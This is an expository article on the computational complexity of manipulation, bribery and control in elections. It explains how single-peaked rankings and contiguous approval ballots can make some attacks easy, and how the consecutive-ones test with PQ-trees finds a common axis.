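# How single-peaked preferences and contiguous approval sets simplify manipulation and bribery in elections

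## Elections, attacks on them, and what computational hardness means

An election selects one or more winners from voters' ballots. Parliaments, shareholders and hiring committees hold elections, and so does some software. A search engine, for example, can combine the results of several others by treating them as voters and web pages as candidates. Computational social choice studies such procedures as computing tasks, and interference is one of its main concerns. Someone who wants a certain candidate to win may vote insincerely, pay other people for their votes, or change who takes part. A computer can quickly work out whether such a plan can succeed under some voting rules, but nobody knows a fast method for others.

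How hard an attack is to compute depends on the ballots as well as the voting rule. In many elections, voters judge the candidates along one dimension, such as left to right, so their ballots follow a regular pattern. Several attacks that are intractable against arbitrary ballots are easy to compute against these patterned ballots, while a few become harder.

### Voting rules

Under approval voting, each voter approves any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The candidates a voter approves form that voter's approval set. Under ranked voting, each voter orders all the candidates from best to worst, without ties.

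Many ranked rules are scoring rules, which give candidates points for their position on each ballot and elect the candidate with the most points. A scoring vector lists the points for each position, and its numbers never increase from left to right. With five candidates, plurality uses the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), so only first places count. Borda uses (4, 3, 2, 1, 0). Veto uses (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), so each voter in effect votes against their least favourite candidate. 2-approval uses (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), which gives a point to each voter's top two candidates. Unlike approval voting, 2-approval requires each voter to support exactly two candidates.

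Suppose that seven voters choose among candidates a, b, c, d and e, who stand in that order from left to right.

| Voters | Ranking | Approval set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | a > b > c > d > e | {a, b} |
| 2 | c > b > d > a > e | {b, c, d} |
| 2 | e > d > c > b > a | {d, e} |

The five rules give the candidates these scores:

| Rule | a | b | c | d | e | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | a |
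| Borda | 14 | 17 | 18 | 13 | 8 | c |
| Veto | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | b, c and d, tied |
| 2-approval | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | b |
| Approval voting | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | b |

Candidate b, whom no voter puts first, wins under two of the rules and comes last under plurality, level with d.

### Manipulation, bribery and control

The attacker wants a preferred candidate, p, to win. Each attack also has a "destructive" version, in which the attacker wants to stop someone from winning. Researchers distinguish three kinds of attack by what the attacker may change.

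In manipulation, a coalition of voters chooses its own ballots while all other ballots stay fixed, so the coalition's size limits what it can do. Under plurality, the two voters on the right of the example can see that e will lose and that a, their least favourite, is about to win. If both put c first, c beats a by 4 to 3.

In bribery, an outsider picks some existing voters and rewrites their ballots. *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2006) began the study of the computational complexity of bribery. The paper's basic problem is to decide, given the candidates, the ballots, a preferred candidate p and a number k, whether the briber can make p a winner by changing at most k ballots.

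Control changes who takes part in an election without altering anyone's ballot. An organiser adds or removes voters or candidates, usually up to some maximum number. If the organiser of the plurality election persuades d and e to withdraw, the two voters on the right vote for c instead, who again wins by 4 to 3. Researchers also study organisers who split the electorate into preliminary rounds.

The definition of each of these attacks must say whether the preferred candidate p has to be the sole winner or may be tied with others. Making p the sole winner can require an extra bribe. In approval voting with c as the preferred candidate, for example, bribing two of the voters who approve {a, b} to approve only c leaves c and d tied with 4 approvals each and b with 3. No two bribes can make c the sole winner, but a third, paid to one of the voters who approve {d, e}, gives c 5 approvals and leaves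 nobody else with more than 3. For most results in this literature, the choice of condition changes only details of the proof. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) follows the older convention of requiring a sole winner in control problems and accepting a tie in manipulation problems.

Voters may also differ in weight and in price. A voter of weight 5 counts as five voters who cast the same ballot, as when shareholders vote by the number of shares they own, and the briber must buy the whole block or none of it. With prices, each voter charges a certain sum for changing a ballot, and the limit k becomes a budget. In the bribery paper, Faliszewski and colleagues showed that bribing weighted voters under plurality is computationally easy when every bribe counts the same, but hard when the voters also have prices. Without prices, the best voter to buy is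 a rival's heaviest supporter, but with prices the briber has to balance weight against cost across many voters at once.

All of these models assume that the attacker knows every ballot, while real attackers have polls at best. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2010) point out in *Using Complexity to Protect Elections*, a non-technical introduction, that this assumption strengthens any result showing that an attack is hard, since an attack that is infeasible with perfect information is no easier with less. But the assumption weakens results showing that an attack is easy, because a fast algorithm that needs all the ballots is a threat only to the extent that somebody can obtain or predict them.

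The names of the attacks sound worse than many of the activities they describe. Adding voters includes registration drives and vans that take elderly people to the polls. On bribery, the 2006 paper denies implying any moral failure by those who take the money and says that "Bribes are simply payments." A campaign planner deciding which voters to spend a limited budget on faces the same computational problem. The smallest number of bribes that would have made a loser win also measures how close that loser came to winning, and it can differ between candidates with the same number of approvals. In the example, c and e both end with 2 approvals. To become the sole winner, c needs three bribes, as above, but e needs only two, because the two voters who approve {b, c, d} can switch to e, and each switch also takes one approval from each of the two leading rivals.

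### Polynomial time and NP-completeness

Trying every possibility is feasible with seven voters but not with seven thousand, so it matters how fast the work grows with the size of the election. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input size, such as the square or the cube. Doubling the input to a cubic algorithm multiplies the work by about eight, which a faster computer can handle. The class P consists of the yes-or-no questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers.

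For many other questions, a proposed solution is easy to check but apparently very hard to find. Suppose a museum needs guides who together speak 40 languages. A hundred people apply, each speaking a few of the languages, and the museum can hire ten. Do any ten applicants cover all 40? Anyone can check a given group of ten in minutes. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten people from a hundred, and more than 10²⁷ ways to choose twenty from two hundred, and nobody knows a method that avoids similar growth in running time on every list of applicants.

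The class NP consists of questions whose "yes" answers can be checked in polynomial time. The museum's problem is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in NP. Any problem in NP can be translated into any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it belongs to NP itself. Researchers prove that an attack on an election is NP-hard by showing how to turn each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an election that can be attacked successfully exactly when the answer to that instance is "yes".

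A hardness result of this kind applies to the full range of inputs and may not hold for some subsets of them. Suppose the museum is hiring guards instead of guides, and the guards must together cover the opening hours, with each free for one unbroken stretch of the day. This is the same problem with hours in place of languages, but it is easy to solve. From the guards who are free in the first hour, the museum chooses the one who can stay latest, then does the same for the first hour still uncovered, and so on until the day is covered. This works because the earlier hours are already covered at each step, so the only difference that matters between the available guards is how late they can stay. Two guides, by contrast, may each speak languages that the other does not, and there is no general way to tell which to prefer.

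### Hardness as protection

Computational hardness is usually a nuisance, but election researchers came to hope for it because of a negative result from the 1970s. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) proved that no significant voting system without an element of chance can rule out strategic voting, in which a voter gets a better outcome by misreporting their preferences. Mark Satterthwaite published a closely related proof two years later. Together, the proofs show that when there are three or more possible winners, a rule that nobody can ever manipulate must make one voter a dictator.

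Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proposed in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* that a rule that is manipulable in principle might be safe in practice if finding the right insincere ballot takes too long. They first showed that plurality and Borda do not provide this protection against a single manipulator who knows the other ballots. The manipulator puts the preferred candidate first, then fills each lower place with any candidate who can be ranked there without overtaking the preferred one. If no remaining candidate fits a place, no ballot can make the preferred candidate win.

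They then found a rule for which the task is NP-complete. It ranks candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win and breaks ties by the total score of the opponents each candidate defeated, much as chess federations do in tournaments. The simple procedure fails for this rule because putting a favourite at the top of the ballot can raise rivals' scores in the tie-break. Computing the winner is still easy, as it must be for the rule to be useful.

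Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick extended the programme to control in 1992, and the 2006 paper on bribery added a third attack. Hardness here means worst-case hardness, which is a weaker guarantee than a security engineer would want, but for two decades most of the work went into finding rules that had it. A polynomial-time algorithm for an attack is therefore bad news for the people who run the election, although such algorithms are usually welcome.

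### Single-peaked rankings

The ballots in hardness proofs tend to be intricate, and real electorates may never produce them. In 1948, the economist Duncan Black described a much tidier kind of electorate, thinking of committees that decide on a number. *Duncan Black* (Vlek, 2009), a set of seminar slides on his paper, gives the legal school-leaving age as an example and notes that Black assumed committee members vote according to their true valuations. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) uses the example of tax rates, where it would be odd for a politician whose favourite rate is 20% to prefer 70% to 40%.

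An axis is a linear order of the candidates, such as from left to right. A collection of rankings is single-peaked if there is an axis such that, whenever candidate y lies between candidates x and z, each voter who prefers x to y also prefers y to z. Equivalently, for any three candidates, no voter ranks the one in the middle on the axis below both of the others.

A voter's preferences can be drawn as a graph, with the candidates along a horizontal line and a mark above each one showing how much the voter likes that candidate. Borda points can serve as the heights. For the voters in the example who rank c first, the heights from a to e are 1, 3, 4, 2 and 0, so a line through the marks climbs to a single peak at c and then falls. For the voters at the two ends, the line only falls or only rises. The ranking a > e > b > d > c is not single-peaked on this axis because its heights, 4, 2, 0, 1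 and 3, form a valley in the middle.

Black's main theorem is that when voters with single-peaked preferences are lined up by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite cannot lose a head-to-head majority vote. In the example this is c, who beats every rival by at least 4 to 3. A rule that always elects the middle voter's favourite also gives no voter a reason to lie, so a referee asked Faliszewski and colleagues why single-peaked electorates should use any other rule. They replied that the voting rule is normally fixed in advance and cannot be swapped when the electorate turns out to be single-peaked. They also noted that even a rule that gives voters no reason to lie can be open to control.

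Walsh (2007), in *Uncertainty in preference elicitation and aggregation*, was the first to ask whether computational hardness remains when the ballots are single-peaked. He found that it does for the rule he examined, single transferable vote with weighted voters. The 2009 paper by Faliszewski, the two Hemaspaandras and Rothe looked at more rules and found that in many cases the hardness disappears. Brandt, Brill and colleagues (2015), in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, extended the inquiry to bribery and concluded that one should be very sceptical of NP-completeness results if the electorate can produce only certain collections of ballots.

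When a hardness proof no longer holds under such a restriction, someone still has to find an efficient algorithm for the attack. The restriction can also limit the attacker. In the standard model, the axis is public knowledge, and the ballots that manipulators cast or bribers dictate must fit it too, since the authorities could otherwise reject them as obviously irregular. Where an efficient algorithm exists, it normally shows both whether an attack is possible and how to carry it out, including which voters to bribe and how they should vote.

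Black's definition of single-peakedness applies to rankings, but an approval ballot contains no ranking. The 2009 paper was, as far as its authors knew, the first to extend the idea to approval voting, where it requires each voter's approved candidates to be contiguous on the axis.

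## Why single-peaked voters approve contiguous sets

Faliszewski and colleagues derive approval ballots from rankings by supposing that each voter has a utility threshold and approves every candidate who reaches it. Thresholds may differ, so one voter may approve one candidate while another with the same ranking approves four. If the rankings are single-peaked, every resulting approval set is contiguous on the axis, wherever the thresholds lie.

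### The threshold argument

Let u(x) be a voter's utility for candidate x and let t be the voter's threshold, so that the voter approves x exactly when u(x) ≥ t. Suppose the voter approves a and c, and b lies between them on the axis. A single-peaked voter never ranks the middle one of three candidates below both of the others, so u(b) is greater than at least one of u(a) and u(c). Both of these are at least t, so u(b) is above t and the voter approves b. The same is true of any candidate between two approved ones, so the approval set has no gaps. The argument also holds for voters who are indifferent between some candidates, provided that u(b) is never lower than both u(a) and u(c).

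The voters from the earlier example rank c > b > d > a > e on the axis a, b, c, d, e. As their threshold falls, their approval set grows from {c} to {b, c}, {b, c, d}, {a, b, c, d} and finally all five candidates. Each step adds a candidate next to the existing block.

Elkind and colleagues prove that a ranking is single-peaked on an axis exactly when its top one, top two, top three and so on are all contiguous. If b lies between a and c but a voter ranks it below both, then approving just enough candidates to include a and c leaves b out. For example, a voter with the ranking a > e > b > d > c who approves two candidates has the non-contiguous approval set {a, e}. If the same voter approves only a, the ballot is contiguous, so a contiguous ballot does not prove that the ranking behind it is single-peaked.

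The formal condition on approval ballots makes no mention of utilities. Write x ◁ y ◁ z when y lies between x and z on the axis, with x on the left, and let Aᵢ be the approval set of voter i. The ballots fit the axis if, for every three candidates with x ◁ y ◁ z and every voter i,

x ∈ Aᵢ and z ∈ Aᵢ together imply y ∈ Aᵢ.

An approval set that meets this condition is an interval ballot. Ballots that approve nobody, one candidate or everybody meet it on any axis. An approval election is a candidate-interval election if there is an axis on which all its ballots are interval ballots. Removing voters or candidates preserves this property, since every remaining triple already met the condition, but adding voters or candidates can break it.

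Interval ballots can also arise without thresholds. In *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain*, Lederer (2025) gives the example of a group choosing when to start dinner, whose members would rather name a range of times than a single minute. In a political election with many candidates, a voter may approve the whole left wing to save the effort of picking one person from it. Some voters may be indifferent between all the candidates they approve, and others may not have looked closely at the rest. An algorithm that relies only on contiguity works equally well in all these cases.

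### From interval ballots back to rankings

An organiser who sees only approval ballots may want to know what contiguity implies about the preferences behind them. Elkind and Lackner (2015), in *Structure in Dichotomous Preferences*, answer this with an equivalence theorem. A ranking refines an approval ballot if it puts every approved candidate above every disapproved one. For any collection of approval ballots, these three statements are either all true or all false:

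- There is an axis on which every ballot is an interval ballot.
- Each voter's ballot has a refinement such that all the refinements are single-peaked on the same axis.
- One can place the voters and candidates on a line and give each voter an approval radius, so that each voter approves exactly the candidates within that distance.

The proof is a cycle of implications that starts by assuming the ballots have single-peaked refinements. Each voter's approved candidates fill the top places of the voter's refinement, so they are contiguous by the threshold argument. The ballots are therefore interval ballots.

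To represent interval ballots on a line, we place the candidates at positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, in the order of the axis. A voter who approves the block from position i to position j stands at its midpoint, (i + j)/2, with radius (j − i)/2, which covers exactly the candidates in that block. A voter who approves nobody can stand at position 0 with radius 0.

To convert positions on the line back into rankings, we rank the candidates for each voter from nearest to farthest. The voter approves the candidates within the radius, so these come before the others. The ranking is single-peaked because distance from the voter increases in both directions. If two candidates are equally far away, moving the voter very slightly breaks the tie.

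In the running example, candidates a to e take positions 1 to 5. The voters who approve {a, b} stand at 1.5 with radius 0.5, those who approve {b, c, d} at 3 with radius 1, and those who approve {d, e} at 4.5 with radius 0.5. Moving the voters at 1.5 and 3 slightly to the left and those at 4.5 slightly to the right reproduces the rankings in the original table. But moving the voters at 3 slightly to the right gives c > d > b > e > a. This ranking is also single-peaked and also refines {b, c, d}, so it is impossible to tell from the ballots alone which of the two is the voters' real ranking.

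The theorem guarantees only that suitable refinements exist. Suppose three voters each approve all of a, b and c, which is an interval ballot on any axis. Refining these ballots arbitrarily could give the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, each of which puts a different candidate last. No axis fits all three, because a single-peaked ranking can only put a candidate from one of the axis's two ends last. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore caution that extending approval ballots to arbitrary rankings and testing those is not a valid way to look for an axis.

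Voters must also be allowed different radii. The ballots {a, b, c}, {b, c, d}, {b} and {c} fit the axis a, b, c, d, but no placement on a line works if all four voters have the same radius. For the voter who approves only b, a and c must be out of reach on either side, so they are more than two radii apart. But the voter who approves {a, b, c} must reach both, so they are at most two radii apart. If b and c swap places on the axis, the voter who approves only c creates the same contradiction.

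### Ballots that no axis fits

Any two approval sets are contiguous on some common axis. One such axis lists the candidates only in the first set, then those in both, then those only in the second, and then everyone else. So only three or more different ballots can lack a common axis, and Elkind and Lackner give two small examples of this.

No axis makes the ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} all contiguous, because one of the three candidates must stand between the other two, and some voter approves only those other two. The rankings lead to the same conclusion. Among these three candidates, any ranking that refines {a, b} puts c last, any that refines {a, c} puts b last, and any that refines {b, c} puts a last, but a single-peaked voter never ranks the middle candidate last.

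The ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} fail for a different reason. Candidate a would have to be next to b, c and d, but a position on a line has only two neighbours. Such ballots could occur in an electorate with three factions, each of which approves its own candidate and a shared compromise candidate. Ordering the voters by faction still makes each candidate's supporters contiguous, which is a different kind of structure that matters later for bribery.

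Recent work on electing committees extends the interval pattern to ballots like these. It uses a notion of dominance, where candidate a dominates candidate b if all of b's supporters, and at least one other voter, approve a. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections*, Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin (2026) call an election antichain single-peaked if the candidates can be placed on a single axis so that, within every group where no candidate dominates another, each voter approves a contiguous set. The ballots {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d} qualify, because a dominates the other three candidates, but {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} do not. In *Computing Thiele Rules on Interval Elections and their Generalizations*, Avramidis, Lassota and colleagues (2026) show that several wider classes of approval elections become candidate-interval elections once the dominated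 candidates are removed.

### How many ballots remain

The leftmost and rightmost approved candidates determine a nonempty interval ballot. With m candidates, there are m(m + 1)/2 ways to choose these two, including cases where they are the same candidate, and the empty ballot adds one more. For 10 candidates, this gives 55 + 1 = 56 interval ballots.

An axis with m candidates has 2^(m − 1) single-peaked rankings. If a ranking is filled in from the bottom, last place must go to a candidate at one of the two ends of the axis, the next place up to one at either end of the candidates that remain, and so on until one candidate is left for first place. With 10 candidates, there are nine choices between two options, which gives 512 rankings.

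| Candidates | Interval ballots | All approval sets | Single-peaked rankings | All rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 120 |
| 10 | 56 | 1,024 | 512 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | 211 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

With three candidates, contiguity excludes only the approval set made up of the two outer ones. The number of contiguous sets grows roughly with the square of the number of candidates, while the number of all possible approval sets doubles with each added candidate. The number of single-peaked rankings also doubles, so an attacker who faces rankings in a large field still has far too many to try one by one.

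An attack can be hard even when few ballots are possible, because the attacker may still have to work out how to divide many voters among those ballots. Under 2-approval with five candidates, a single-peaked voter's top two are always neighbours on the axis, so a ballot can approve only one of four pairs: a and b, b and c, c and d, or d and e. Faliszewski and colleagues proved that manipulation by a coalition of weighted voters is still NP-hard in this case.

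A small election shows why the problem is hard. In it, the coalition wants c to win or tie for first place, and its members have a total weight of 2K. The other voters have given K points each to a, b, d and e, and none to c. Each of the four possible pairs contains exactly one of b and d, so b and d will always finish with 4K points between them. Candidate c can get at most 2K. The coalition therefore succeeds only if every member supports c and if b and d finish with exactly 2K points each. This requires splitting the members into two groups of equal total weight, and deciding whether a list of numbers can be split this way is a well-known NP-complete problem. Walsh's hardness result for single transferable vote already holds for three candidates, who allow only four single-peaked rankings.

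### Ballots without the preferred candidate

The efficient algorithms for approval voting depend on the fact that a nonempty interval ballot that omits the preferred candidate p lies entirely on one side of p on the axis. If the ballot contained a candidate on each side, p would lie between two approved candidates, and the triple condition would put p on the ballot as well.

With 10 candidates and p in fifth place from the left, 30 of the 56 interval ballots contain p. Of the other 26, 10 lie to the left of p, 15 lie to the right and one is empty. By contrast, of the 512 arbitrary approval sets that leave out p, 465 contain candidates from both sides.

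Because approval sets are contiguous, each voter who does not approve p supports rivals on only one side of p. In the running example with c as the preferred candidate, changing an {a, b} ballot to {c} takes one approval each from a and b but does not change the scores of d or e. If the briber bribes only voters who do not approve p, the two sides of the axis affect each other only through the number of bribes, which determines p's final score and how much of the budget is spent. A non-contiguous ballot such as {a, e} would also connect the two sides, because bribing that voter weakens a rival on each.

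### When the threshold account fails

The threshold argument assumes that a single issue determines how much voters like the candidates. Suppose that a, b and c stand from left to right on taxes, but that a and c oppose a new airport while b supports it. A voter who cares about both issues may well approve a and c and reject b. If the airport matters more than taxes to everyone, a different axis may fit the ballots, but if both issues matter, there may be no axis that fits. Elkind and colleagues cite a 2013 analysis of Irish election data which found that the rankings were close to single-peaked in two dimensions. They expect that real data will rarely fit a strict one-dimensional pattern. Sometimes only a few candidates break the pattern, and *Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2026) treats this as a common case. Faliszewski and colleagues note that even when one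 issue dominates, some maverick voters may care about something else.

Strategic voting can also break the pattern when all preferences are single-peaked. For example, a voter may rank b > c > d > a > e and sincerely approve b, c and d. If c is the main rival of b, the voter may drop c but keep d to help it against e. The resulting ballot {b, d} has a gap, and no threshold could have produced it because the voter prefers c to d. If the voter instead drops both c and d, this only raises the threshold, and the ballot {b} is still contiguous.

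## Testing the ballots and finding the axis

A computer can quickly determine whether a set of ballots fits some axis, even if nobody knows the axis in advance. Checking a known axis is easy because it only requires looking for gaps in each ballot. When the axis is unknown, there are usually far too many possible orders to try them all, so efficient methods use each ballot to narrow them down.

### The consecutive-ones problem

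We can represent the ballots as a table of 0s and 1s, with a row for each voter, a column for each candidate, and a 1 wherever the voter approves the candidate. A ballot is contiguous in the order of the columns exactly when the 1s in its row are consecutive. The ballots therefore have an axis exactly when some order of the columns makes the 1s in every row consecutive. Deciding whether such an order exists is the consecutive-ones problem. In the following example, none of the four ballots is contiguous in the first order, but all of them are in the second.

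| Ballot | Columns c, a, e, b, d | Columns a, b, c, d, e |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 0 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 |
| {b, c, d} | 1 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 |
| {c, d} | 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 0 |
| {d, e} | 0 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 |

Fulkerson and Gross (1965) first defined the problem in *Incidence Matrices and Interval Graphs*, after encountering it in genetics. Biologists could test whether the damaged stretches of two mutant genes overlapped, and wanted to know whether the results were consistent with genes whose parts are arranged in a line.

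The method that Fulkerson and Gross set out in a 1964 memorandum for the RAND Corporation starts from pairs of sets, which here are ballots. Two ballots overlap if they share a candidate and each also contains a candidate that the other lacks. The number of shared candidates determines how far their blocks overlap on the axis. The ballots {a, b} and {b, c, d} share one candidate, and either block can go on the left because the reverse of an axis is also an axis. This is the only arbitrary choice. The ballot {d, e} overlaps {b, c, d} but shares no candidate with {a, b}, so it must extend past {b, c, d} on the side away from {a, b}. The method places further ballots in the same way, and stops if a new one shares the wrong number of candidates with a ballot already in place.

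Two ballots belong to the same group if a chain of overlapping ballots connects them. Fulkerson and Gross proved that if each group has an axis, the whole collection has one too. With n different ballots, their method needs on the order of n² pairwise comparisons.

Booth and Lueker (1975), in *Linear Algorithms to Recognize Interval Graphs*, found a faster method that uses a data structure called a PQ-tree and runs in time proportional to the size of the input. Their 1976 journal article, *Testing for the consecutive ones property, interval graphs, and graph planarity*, also uses PQ-trees to test whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. For approval ballots, Elkind and Lackner give the bound as O(mn) for m candidates and n voters, which means the number of steps is at most a constant times the number of entries in the table. With 20 candidates and 10,000 voters, the table has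 200,000 entries, which a computer can process quickly.

Identical ballots can share one row. An axis over 20 candidates allows at most 211 different ballots, so an election with more than that has no axis.

### How a PQ-tree works

The leaves of a PQ-tree are the candidates, and reading them from left to right gives one possible order. The nodes where the tree branches show which other orders are possible. The branches below a P-node can be put in any order, but the order of those below a Q-node can only be reversed as a whole.

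The tree starts with all the candidates under a single P-node, so every order is possible. The algorithm then takes the ballots one at a time and changes the tree so that each ballot's approved candidates stay together. It first labels each node as full, empty or partial, depending on whether the voter approves all, none or some of the candidates below it. Full and empty groups can move as units, but a partial group must have its approved candidates at one edge, where they can join the rest of the ballot. A contiguous block has only two ends, so at most two separate groups can be partial. If the tree cannot be arranged this way, the algorithm stops and reports that there is no axis.

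The next table shows what happens with the four ballots from the example. Round brackets stand for P-nodes and square brackets for Q-nodes.

| Ballot added | Tree afterwards | Possible orders |
|---|---|---|
| None | (a b c d e) | 120 |
| {a, b} | ((a b) c d e) | 48 |
| {b, c, d} | ([a b (c d)] e) | 8 |
| {c, d} | ([a b (c d)] e) | 8 |
| {d, e} | [a b c d e] | 2 |

The first ballot keeps a and b together. The second approves b but not a, so b must be between a and the pair c and d. Candidates c and d can still swap places, and e can go at either end. The ballot {c, d} changes nothing, because the tree already keeps c and d together. Finally, {d, e} requires d and e to be neighbours, which leaves only the order a, b, c, d, e and its reverse.

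Without {d, e}, eight orders remain, or four if we count an order and its reverse as one:

- a, b, c, d, e
- a, b, d, c, e
- e, a, b, c, d
- e, a, b, d, c

Candidates c and d can swap places on the axis because exactly the same voters approve them. Elkind and Lackner note that such candidates are always interchangeable. Candidate e has no approvals in this case, so the only restriction on its position is that it can't be in the middle.

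Adding {a, c} to the original four ballots leaves no valid axis, because the tree has already fixed the order a, b, c, d, e, in which b separates a from c. Three of the ballots are enough to cause the conflict. {a, b} and {a, c} are both contiguous only if a lies between b and c, but then {b, c, d} is not contiguous, because it contains b and c without a.

The method is correct because, as Booth and Lueker show, each step removes exactly those orders that would split the new ballot. The same axes therefore remain whatever sequence the algorithm takes the ballots in.

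The finished tree represents every valid axis. The number of valid axes is the product of k! for each P-node with k branches and 2 for each Q-node. If every voter approves exactly one candidate, the ballots never change the tree, and all m! orders of the m candidates are valid. For 20 candidates, the tree then has one P-node and 20 leaves but represents 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

### Tests for ranked ballots

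The same table can test whether rankings are single-peaked. Each ranking of m candidates becomes m rows, one each for its top one, top two, top three and so on, since these sets are all contiguous exactly when the ranking is single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues trace this conversion to Bartholdi and Trick, who used it in 1986 for the first polynomial-time test, which takes on the order of m²n steps for n rankings. Doignon and Falmagne reduced this to mn + m² in 1994, and Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk reduced it to mn in 2008.

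These later tests work directly on the rankings and build the axis from the outside in. Only the candidates at the two ends can come last, so no axis exists if voters rank three different candidates last. Otherwise, the tests place the one or two last-ranked candidates, remove them from the rankings and repeat. The candidates already placed often determine which side the next one goes on.

Rankings leave less freedom in choosing the axis than approval ballots do. If every voter ranks the same group of candidates above all others, reversing that group on a valid axis produces another valid axis. Doignon and Falmagne proved that such reversals can turn any valid axis into any other. In the PQ-tree that represents these axes, every branching point is therefore a Q-node. One of their examples, with three voters and nine candidates, fits 16 axes.

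As noted earlier, turning approval ballots into arbitrary rankings and testing those is not a valid way to look for an axis. An approval ballot supplies only one of the m rows, and the ranking adds others that nothing on the ballot supports. Suppose someone completes the four ballots from the example alphabetically, first among the approved candidates and then among the rest:

- {a, b} becomes a > b > c > d > e.
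- {b, c, d} becomes b > c > d > a > e.
- {c, d} becomes c > d > a > b > e.
- {d, e} becomes d > e > a > b > c.

The fourth ranking puts c last, so c must be at an end of the axis and can have only one neighbour. But b and c are the top two in the second ranking, and c and d are the top two in the third, so c would need both b and d as neighbours. The test reports that there is no axis, although the axis a, b, c, d, e fits all four ballots.

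If the completed rankings pass, the axis also fits the ballots, but if they fail, another completion might still pass. Each of these four ballots has 12 completions, so there are 20,736 combinations, and this number grows exponentially with the number of voters. The consecutive-ones test avoids this problem because it uses only the ballots themselves.

### A given axis or an unknown one

Although a fast test exists, most research on attacks uses the standard model, in which the axis is public knowledge. Walsh introduced this convention, and Faliszewski and colleagues follow it. An input is then valid only if all ballots fit the stated axis, including those of voters whom an organiser might add. The alternative is to ask whether any axis both fits the ballots and allows the attack to succeed.

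The choice of axis does not matter when the attacker does not write any ballots. Whether adding or removing certain voters makes p win depends only on the count, which is the same on every axis. The algorithm uses the axis to find which voters to add or remove, and any valid axis will do. Faliszewski and colleagues confirm that their algorithms for adding and deleting voters under approval voting work in both models, as do their results for adding and deleting candidates under plurality.

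When the attacker does write ballots, the axis determines which ones are allowed. For example, the ballots {a, b}, {b, c, d} and {c, d} fit four axes. A manipulator may cast {a, e} if the official axis is e, a, b, c, d, but not if it is a, b, c, d, e. If there is no official axis, the manipulator's ballot can narrow the set of possible axes, and casting {a, e} would prevent the next voter from casting {d, e}. Under approval voting, an attacker can often avoid this restriction by approving only p, because that ballot fits every axis. Whether bribed ballots must also fit the axis is a separate modeling choice that matters for some kinds of bribery.

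With rankings, the position of p on the axis can decide whether manipulation is hard. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2016), in *Modeling Single-Peakedness for Votes with Ties*, studied coalitions of weighted voters under the five-candidate scoring vector (4, 3, 2, 0, 0). The problem is easy if p is at an end of the axis, because the coalition's members can all put p first without hurting its chances, and only one single-peaked ranking does that. The problem is NP-complete when p has one candidate on one side and three on the other, but it is solvable in polynomial time when p is exactly in the middle, even though more rankings are available there. If the honest rankings fit several axes, choosing a different axis can therefore turn an easy problem into a hard one, although it also changes which ballots the coalition may cast.

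A known axis also makes ballots easier to test when voters provide only partial rankings. Elkind and colleagues report a 2020 result by Fitzsimmons and Lackner that deciding whether such rankings can be completed to fit a common axis is NP-complete. If the axis is given, this can be decided in polynomial time.

Control also raises the question of when the ballots must fit an axis, since they may fit one before the attack but not after it, or the other way round. Suppose the registered voters cast {a, b}, {b, c, d} and {c, d}, and two unregistered voters would cast {a, e} and {d, e}. If the organiser added either voter, the ballots would still fit an axis. If the organiser added both, they would not, because e would have to be next to both a and d while b, c and d stay together. Under the given-axis convention, this input is invalid even if the organiser would add only one voter.

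Deleting a voter or a candidate can create an axis where there was none. The ballots {a, b}, {b, c, d}, {c, d}, {d, e} and {a, c} have no axis, but the first four do. Similarly, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} have no axis, but without c they become {a, b}, {a} and {b}, which fit either order of the two remaining candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues consider requiring the ballots to fit an axis only after the deletion, but prefer to require it beforehand. Under the looser rule, the organiser would have to use the same limited number of deletions both to help p and to make the ballots fit an axis, and the voters who do most harm to p might not be the ones whose ballots break the pattern.

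## Why bribing approval voters is hard without a common axis

The bribery problem for approval voting is to decide whether changing at most k ballots can make p win or tie for first place. In a 2006 paper, Faliszewski and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete if voters may approve any set of candidates. Their proof relies on collections of ballots that usually fit no axis, so it does not show that bribery is hard in candidate-interval elections.

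### Choosing whom to bribe

A briber who wants p to win can do no better than have each bribed voter approve only p, because adding p to a ballot never hurts p, and neither does removing a rival. Manipulators under approval voting can simply cast this ballot, but a briber still has to choose which voters to pay.

Voters who already approve p are the least useful to bribe. Bribing one gives p no new approvals, so p gains at most one approval on any given rival. Bribing any other voter, as Brandt and colleagues point out, gains p at least one approval on every rival. The briber should therefore bribe all the other voters before any of p's supporters, and by then every voter approves p, so no rival can be ahead.

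Extra bribes of this kind do no harm, so we can assume that the briber uses all k. This fixes p's final score at its current score plus k. If a rival currently has more approvals than that, the difference is the rival's surplus, and at least that many of the bribed voters must currently approve the rival. The briber needs k voters who together remove every rival's surplus, which resembles the museum's search for ten guides who together speak 40 languages.

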